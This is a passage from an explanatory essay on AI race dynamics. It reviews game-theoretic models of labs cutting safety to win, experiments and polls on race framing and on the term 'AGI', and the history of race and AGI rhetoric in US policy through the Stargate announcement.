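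Fudenberg and Koh model a race with no finish line, in which two firms choose how fast to improve their AI, from not at all to a maximum speed. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. A safety standard rises at its own steady pace, and whenever the better AI is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Between racing forever and keeping pace with the safety standard, only racing is stable if the danger is low, and only keeping pace is stable if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both are stable.

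One of their examples falls in the middle range. From a level start, their formulas give each firm a value of 0.40 if both keep pace with safety and about 0.34 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing. With the same profits and dangers, the firms might therefore both race or both keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. Talk of a race could start one by convincing each firm that the other will race, even if nobody's estimate of the prize changes. The simple contest leaves out this effect.

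### Racing by cutting safety

In AI, a competitor can also gain time by being less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of this choice that later work still starts from:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*. A larger *μ* makes skill matter more compared with skimping on safety.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
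3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". When *e* is zero, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is one, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Enmity equals what a team gets when it succeeds minus what it gets when a rival succeeds, so it is this model's prize gap.

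In the simplest case, teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, since the difference only matters if the AI works. But with *n* teams, the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

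The next table uses their formulas with *μ* set to 2 and shows the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity never makes the outcome safer, and adding teams usually makes it worse. Information about capability also increases the danger, which surprised them. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team cuts safety just far enough to stay ahead of the second, which can mean taking almost no precautions if the two are close. But if enmity is low and skill hardly matters, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's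 capability than only their own.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about information. They suppose that firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds, which can make pacing collapse when the danger is in the middle range. The two results differ because teams in the older model choose their safety only once and cannot respond to what rivals do. Transparency helps if it lets competitors catch someone breaking a truce, but it can make things worse when there is no truce.

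Armstrong and colleagues write about "the first proper AI" and never use the term "AGI". They assume that the first such machine will be extremely powerful. Their argument that a prize for crossing a threshold first leads competitors to cut corners does not depend on the term.

### Whether a shared disaster restrains anyone

One might expect competitors to hold back if a disaster would destroy them all. Two models from 2026 disagree about this.

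Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, compares deploying AGI first with letting a rival do it. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and creates value *V*, of which the loser gets a share *S*. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss *D*. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

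The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares them. Leading is the better choice when *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, an unsafe system would cause a disaster that costs each side 100, and the loser gets nothing. Either side will deploy once the system is worth 20, even though deployment breaks even only at 120. If the disaster would cost each side 1,000, the break-even value rises to 1,020, but the sides still deploy at 20. Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region".

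The result depends heavily on the belief that the winner takes everything. If the loser gets a quarter of the value, neither side deploys until the system is worth 40. If the loser gets half, neither side gains anything by going first. Tan takes the loser's share to be close to zero because AGI would let its owner dominate every field, but this is an assumption of the model, which does not test it.

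Fear of disaster can even speed up deployment when each side trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a side thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, deploying first lowers the expected loss, by the side's own estimate, from 50 to 40. That reduction of 10 covers the cost of deployment, so the side would deploy even if the system had no other value.

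In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that fear of losing control could instead lead countries to halt work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, so *W* is the winner's advantage. A country that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which means a loss of *C* for both countries, while one that wins after pausing has no such risk.

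In one case, two countries are equally capable, the winner's advantage is at its full value of 1, and there is fairly little uncertainty about who would win. According to the model's formulas, a country then does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if it thinks losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It does best to pause while the rival races only if it thinks losing control is at least 8.9 times as bad. Between those thresholds, each country prefers to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one country is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

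The two models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what each country expects the other to do and whether a delay would make the technology safer. In Tan's model, if one country waits, its rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so waiting does not reduce the risk. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, pausing makes a country's own victory safe, and both countries can pause together.

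Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that people increasingly fear losing control. These signs don't show whether any government thinks losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, let alone 8.9 times.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a milder form of Tan's trap among firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to have negative value. Giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier, and this would be true even if the money was raised on inflated hopes.

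### A race with numbers attached

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan tries to work out how much of a race comes from competition for the prize. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stand to gain. If none occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chances.

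In this contest, a lab's chance of winning depends on the difference between arrival dates, rather than the ratio between efforts as in the two-player example. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this distinction in 1989. In Gan's main case, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
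|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but a head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs in the top row rush partly because they want the prize and partly because each ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two. Removing the prize contest first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. In a lower-risk case, where racing brings a 25% chance of catastrophe, this closes 69% of the gap.

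The order in which the two causes are removed matters because their effects multiply. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, which triples the strength of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. If the labs first start counting all of the danger, the contest accounts for less of the gap. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the main case and 44% in the lower-risk case. The larger figures are accurate, but they come from removing the contest first, which gives it the largest share.

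Gan's model uses a scenario and assumptions, not measurements from real labs. The 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that labs spend 5% of it on safety, and that the prize makes up half of everything the labs stand to own at the end. He assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the value of a head start so that they choose that amount.

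This last step limits what the results can show. Impatience and disregard for the other labs are too weak to explain the assumed speed, so the contest has to account for the rest. Someone who thinks that labs hurry for another reason, such as investors who demand quick growth, could attribute the rest to that reason instead. The fit also fails if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if full speed brings less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, because then no value for a head start makes labs choose the assumed research share.

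One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab. A company that quits the race because it no longer believes in the prize would therefore reduce the danger somewhat, but most of it would remain while the others still believe.

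Complete openness works as well as the common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own research adds. The faster findings spread, the less a lab gains from hurrying, which makes Arbel and Tokson's point about leaking knowledge more precise. Gan warns that in practice labs publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read what they publish.

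Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits from September 2026, and concludes that it will not slow the race. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs spend more on safety. If every lab spent 25% on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even if the labs responded by raising their research share to 75%. Without that response, it would fall further.

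In the model, labs choose how fast to go and the accord sets no limit on speed, so the finding that their speed does not change follows almost directly from the setup. Audits might also affect what labs expect of each other, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model those expectations determine whether labs race or pace. Gan leaves this effect out, but he notes that the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so the effect may be small.

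### What the models take as given

In all the models, a smaller gap between the winner's and loser's prizes makes the race less intense, whether it appears as lower enmity, a larger share for the loser or a head start that counts for less. The size of the effect varies. Halving the gap halves spending in the two-player contest, but halving the value of a head start in Gan's model cuts capability research by more than four fifths. These models don't show how much OpenAI or China would slow down if people stopped believing in a decisive prize.

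The modeller also chooses the size of the prize. None of the models explains why a chief executive or minister believes the prize is 400 rather than 40, or whether hearing the term "AGI" influenced that belief. The models also assume that competitors calculate their best move correctly, an assumption researchers can test by having people play a race game in a laboratory.

Actual spending alone can't settle the matter either. In the two-player example, a company will spend 40 if it expects ordinary success in AI to be worth 40 more than failure and also sees a 30% chance of a threshold prize worth 400. A company that has never heard of a threshold will also spend 40 if it expects ordinary success to be worth 160 more than failure. The two companies would respond differently only to news about whether the threshold exists.

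## Experiments and polls on race framing and on wording

Experiments can test some of the race models' assumptions. A researcher can give randomly chosen people a different message, word or incentive and compare them with everyone else in the study. If the two groups' answers or actions differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment must be the cause. Few researchers have done this for talk of an AI race, and most of their experiments test later steps in the argument that AGI talk fuels an arms race, after people have already heard that a race is on.

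### What race messages do to opinion

The best-known test comes from a 2018 survey of Americans, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported in January 2019 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that "an AI arms race is beginning" and that the United States and China were investing billions in AI for weapons, surveillance and propaganda. Some people then read a short news article with one of three messages:

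- Nationalist: America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- Risk: the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- Common humanity: the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that risked a worse arms race. They also asked whether America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. The messages mostly had little effect, but the risk message cut agreement with more military investment by 27%.

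That result is less solid than it looks. The common-humanity message also warned of catastrophic war, yet it had no clear effect, so Musk's name or the exact wording may have mattered more than the argument. Testing three messages on two questions also makes six comparisons, which raises the chance that one would stand out by luck.

The control group also read that an arms race was beginning, which is a bigger problem for the race charge. The experiment therefore compares ways of talking about a race and can't show what happens when nobody mentions one. If news of a race is enough to make people keener to compete, it had already affected everyone in the survey. None of the messages mentioned AGI, a threshold or a decisive prize. Zhang and Dafoe tested part of the last link in the chain, namely whether people who have been told about a race want their own side to speed up.

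Many respondents also saw no conflict between the two policies. Answers to the two questions were barely correlated (−0.05), and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. GovAI concludes that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain the trade-off.

*International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 conference poster by Zhang and Zu, describes a pilot experiment in which 199 Americans read about a technology and said whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. The descriptions randomly varied whether the technology was average or among the most advanced, with great economic potential, and whether it belonged to an American firm, a friendly country or a competitor. Foreign ownership lowered support by about half a standard deviation, while calling the technology highly advanced made almost no difference.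 The comparison between friendly countries and competitors is unclear, because the poster's averages show more support for technology from friendly countries but its regression has the opposite sign.

If the larger study that Zhang and Zu plan has the same result, it will suggest that national rivalry affects opinion even without grand claims about the technology. But a sample of 199 people is too small to rule out a modest effect of such claims, and "great economic potential" is a much weaker claim than AGI.

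Predictions of disaster also seem to move the public less than one might expect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. The test concerned political mobilisation rather than racing, but it is weak evidence against the idea that dramatic talk of an AGI threshold easily stirs up ordinary people, though executives may respond differently.

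### How people play a race

A survey can show what people approve of, but not what they would do with a rival beside them and a prize at stake. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the part of companies racing to develop a technology. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the decisions of 338, from 172 pairs. The rules were:

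1. In each round, both players choose at the same moment between a safe move, worth one step, and an unsafe move, worth one and a half.
2. An unsafe move also pays more at once: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival plays safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival plays unsafe.
3. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round.
4. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100. Players who tie get 50 each.
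5. The winner, or each player in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of that player's moves that were unsafe.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and a person's general taste for risk would affect how often they chose the unsafe move. Both predictions failed, and the groups at 60% and 90% behaved almost identically.

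The game's rules may explain this. The table gives a player's expected payoff over nine rounds, the average race length, against a rival who always plays safe.

| Player's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Eight safe, one unsafe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Nine unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize instead of half, and it adds little danger at any level of risk, though making only unsafe moves is a terrible plan when the risk is 90%. The rival can see an unsafe move and respond with another. So even players who understood the danger perfectly had good reason to make some unsafe moves, and players in all three groups often did.

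Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after the first players did not behave as their model had predicted. This group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to a figure caption, there was more unsafe play in the two riskier groups, while the regressions and the model indicate less.

The more interesting findings are exploratory, meaning the two researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose the unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms may race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other. But the result is fairly fragile. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a type of regression that allows for some pairs being more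 reckless than others. With that type, the effect was less than half as large as in the comparable exploratory regression and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the study its title, is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, being ahead was associated with fewer unsafe moves, but this was statistically significant only in a regression that also controlled for the player's first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe rival, those further ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to make another.

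Even if these patterns are all real, the experiment can't show how race framing affects behavior. It tests the step from being in a race to taking less care. All the players heard the same story about competing companies and competed for the same prize of 100, and only the risk varied. Nobody played a version without a race, or one in which second place paid nearly as well as first. The risk was also private, so a reckless winner could ruin only themselves, whereas in most models of AI races the catastrophe is shared.

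Older experiments come closer to testing the effect of the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han cite laboratory contests in which people often took greater risks when the rewards were closer to winner-take-all, or when they had little chance of winning. This supports the models' general claim that competitors are less careful when the gap between the rewards for winning and losing is larger. But the gap in those contests was a sum of money set by the experimenter, not a belief people had picked up from talk about AGI.

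*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game, in races with two to five players, and found no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded quite differently to their rivals and to their position in the race. Some could repeat the rules but failed to keep track of the score, and presenting the game in a different but equivalent way could change their later moves. This sensitivity makes language models risky substitutes for people in studies of framing, because a frame's effect on the model could be mistaken for an effect on humans.

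### Whether the name matters

Wording experiments bear on the first step in both charges, that a word affects what people believe about the thing it names. The most thorough is by Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In their first study, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model", and rated whatever it brought to mind, with no other information about the system.

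On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the competence of "artificial intelligence" at about 4.0, "algorithm" at 3.8 and "sophisticated statistical model" at 3.4. They also rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the alternatives, and less controllable than a "computer" or a "robot". So a name alone can raise expectations, but a grander name doesn't always raise them further, since "computer" scored 4.2 for competence, not significantly different from "artificial intelligence".

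The choice of term explained 44% of the differences in how familiar people found the system but only 18% of the differences in how competent they thought it was. In a second study, 622 people read about either a manager or a system that assigned work to an employee or evaluated his performance. The system had one of six names, and the name affected how people judged it, including how much they trusted it.

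An earlier experiment, *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* (2020), collected words that people associate with AI in a preliminary study of 705 participants, then measured how such words affect anxiety about AI in a second study of 552. The wording mattered, and people felt more positive about computers than about robots or "new technologies".

These studies are good evidence that names have some effect. But participants in Langer and colleagues' first study had only the name to go on, so it is no surprise that they used it. A name has less influence on people who know more about a product, and an investor deciding whether to buy shares in OpenAI can also look at its sales, its costs and what its latest model can do.

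No published experiment appears to have given some people the term "AGI" and others a different term for the same system. This gap is surprising in a dispute about one word's influence, since such an experiment would cost little. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of language that describes AI in human terms, has a suitable design. Participants gave their opinions before and after reading a randomly assigned packet of news and other material whose wording varied. A similar study could call one system either "AGI" or "powerful AI", and independently vary whether its arrival is described as a single moment or a gradual climb. Participants could then be asked how fast America should go and how much of their own money they would invest. Their answers could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the idea that the system arrives at a single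 moment.

Forecasting surveys offer a rough substitute. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, Americans' median forecast was two years for "artificial general intelligence" and five years for both "human-level AI" and "superintelligence". Many definitions make AGI at least human-level, so it is odd that people expected it three years earlier. They may have taken "general" to mean something less demanding, such as a chatbot that can discuss anything. If so, the term "AGI" makes the future seem closer because it suggests a less capable system, which is not the mechanism that critics describe.

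*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* is a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It asked about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI rather than "AGI" and "superintelligence", and 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and superhuman AI within five. The other survey found almost the same result for "AGI" and "superintelligence". The surveys used different samples and definitions, so the match could be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that the better-known terms lead people to expect such AI sooner.

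### Leading China or slowing down

Polls can show whether the public believes America must win the AI race, though not what causes that belief. The results depend a good deal on how pollsters ask the question. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 adults rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND takes this as a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest America must win, but a 6 is barely above the middle of the scale, and about 57% gave at least an 8.

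Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, using a scale of words instead of numbers. 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not important at all. The share answering extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and it was more than twice as high among people over 65 as among those under 30. Only 12% thought America was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. With so few people believing America is ahead, support for leading should be higher if fear of losing a race automatically made people want to race.

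*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

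Polls that make people choose between AI safety and America's lead in AI have produced different results. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter regulation even if America might lose its lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that people in a September Politico poll were split over whether to slow down and potentially fall behind, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The wording may explain the difference, since the first poll asked about stricter rules and the second about slowing down, which may sound more like giving up. Opinion could also have shifted in the five months between the polls. Telling these explanations apart would require a poll that randomly assigns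 respondents to one of the two questions.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the most detail on wording. The institute, which advocates oversight of advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight using eight different wordings.

| What the question offered | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards rather than no regulation | 78% | 8% |
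| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| A focus on safety review rather than on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, rather than a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required rather than voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led rather than company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

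Oversight won in all eight versions, which suggests that its popularity doesn't depend on any single phrase. But the 19-point range is a poor measure of the effect of framing, because the questions propose different policies. The least popular version is also the only one that mentions national security.

In the same survey, support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative offered. When the only other choice was data centres with no rules for AI, 57% of voters wanted the ban. When voters could choose data centres with safety rules instead, support for an identically worded ban fell to 38%. A poll that offers only racing or losing may therefore find more support for racing than one that also offers an agreement with China.

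Polls by advocates deserve some suspicion, especially when the respondents volunteer for online panels. But *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found even broader agreement in September, with 86% favouring independent safety standards for AI companies.

The pattern extends beyond America. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented policies whose features varied at random. This design measures how much each feature matters without asking about it directly. Participants chose policies that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than policies that aimed at innovation.

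China was the only country where this preference was not statistically significant, although it pointed the same way. The two leading AI powers also differed from the other five countries, where participants preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese participants preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where opinion tends to follow a country's competitive position. That would mean people's attitudes reflect their country's position in the contest as well as how it is described.

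Americans who want their country to lead in AI don't necessarily want it to act alone. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, analysed the survey in which 72% had rated American leadership at 6 or more. Asked whom they would trust most to manage increasingly capable AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who chose some form of management, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies.

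### Executives, officials and investors

These experiments and polls are weak evidence about the people whom critics accuse of racing. A few executives decide how fast the leading labs go, and a few officials decide what to do about China. In the simple contest model, spending depends on what the competitors believe about the prize, so the public's beliefs don't affect it. A lab that wants to raise $10 billion likewise needs only enough believers to supply the money, even if everyone else has doubts.

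Poll respondents also give up nothing by saying that AI should slow down. An executive at an AI company might agree with them and still race, because slowing down may mean losing customers and staff to a rival.

In surveys that separate out people closer to power or to the technology, their answers differ somewhat from the public's. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. RAND found that Americans who called themselves more familiar with AI cared more about leading in it, but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND interprets this as a wish to seize the opportunities of a promising technology. If so, they have a motive to compete that doesn't depend on believing in a decisive prize.

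The best-known survey of AI researchers gives little support to the idea that the whole field is chasing AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 researchers for a report on the future of AI research. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 77% preferred to give priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over "the direct pursuit of AGI", and that 76% thought scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. Salvaggio, like Blili-Hamelin, is a critic who wants the field to abandon AGI as its goal. The wording of the first question favours the majority's answer, since few people would defend an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. The second result predates the advances of 2026. Most researchers also don't control a lab's budget, and a company can pursue AGI with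 the minority who believe in it.

Voters can still pressure leaders through elections. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and that data centres had become an issue in major races before the midterm elections. Trump nevertheless opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

His reason resembles a set of beliefs that few pollsters ask about. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. The polls on China instead measure whether people think America should lead in AI. A person can want that for the sake of jobs, pride or military security without holding any of these beliefs.

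## How AGI and race language were used in American policy

American politicians and companies spoke of an AI race with China for years before AGI became a common subject in Washington. This is a problem for the claim that talk of AGI led to the race. Policy documents can establish the order of events and often show who asked for what and who got it, but they can't show what a government would have done if nobody had talked about AGI or a race.

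### Race talk before AGI

Transformer dates the fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described a contest at least as important as the space race. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, the company's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argued before the Senate that American companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors" if America restricted technologies such as facial recognition.

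The race argument can be made about facial recognition, which is a long way from AGI, because it requires only a rival and something to lose, not a threshold to reach. Military race talk didn't depend on AGI either. In 2019 Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the armed forces. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

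One early pitch did combine talk of AGI with talk of a race. According to *New Yorker* reporting cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. This closely matches what critics describe, but the pitch doesn't seem to have worked. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

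Policymakers in Washington became more receptive to talk of AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The main American measure against Chinese AI had taken effect the month before, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI.

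*Transformer* attributes the policy of containing China partly to concern about AGI, but it also says key members of the administration became increasingly concerned only after ChatGPT's release. The case that AGI influenced the policy earlier rests on less senior people. *WIRED* traced the key work on the controls to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had once researched existential risk at Oxford. He may well have been thinking about AGI before his superiors were.

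### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It was the top recommendation of 32, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. The recommendation used the term AGI for a capability that a country either has or lacks, and implied a benefit to having it first.

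The Commission defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equaled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so Congress would have paid for a wartime effort without knowing when it was finished.

Much of the money would have gone to industry. The Commission asked for "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, according to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

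A dispute over the evidence began at once. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, all in the passages recommending the programme, and gives no evidence for Helberg's claim. It also refers repeatedly to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Critics recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

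The missing evidence is a much worse fault than the mistakes about product names, because the case for hurrying depended on that evidence. The naming mistakes matter less than critics suggested, since someone can make them and still be right that AGI would change the balance of power.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, defended it in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they thought. No evidence about China could refute this argument, because a reassuring report might only mean that the surprise was still to come. The argument could be rational if getting AGI first would give a country a decisive advantage, but Kuiken said little about how large the advantage would be. When Axios asked whether humans might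 lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese, which didn't address whether humans could control it.

Kuiken also explained that he chose AGI as the goal because it "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and because it was critical for the United States to move first. This supports, unusually directly, the first steps in the argument that talk of AGI fuels an arms race. Companies had given the whole field's goal one name, and an official took AGI to be where the field was heading and concluded that his country had to get there first. However, this shows only how one commissioner reasoned, and his advice did not bind Congress.

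Congress was slow to take up the proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating their report while lawmakers concentrated on the budget. The term AGI did enter federal law that December, but in a much more modest measure. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study future AI, including systems that might reach AGI.

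### Stargate and the AI Action Plan

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate with Altman, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Stargate was the companies' plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Son promised AGI soon, and Altman spoke of building it in America. Trump talked about jobs and about keeping the technology from competitors such as China, and he offered to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity.

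The $500 billion was private money, so the companies wanted permits, electricity and the president's support rather than large federal funding. Trump did support the project, but it is unclear whether AGI had anything to do with his support. He gave other reasons, and his liking for big construction projects was probably enough.

The same day, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which sells training data and has military contracts, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The ad included a code that linked to a five-point plan for doing so.

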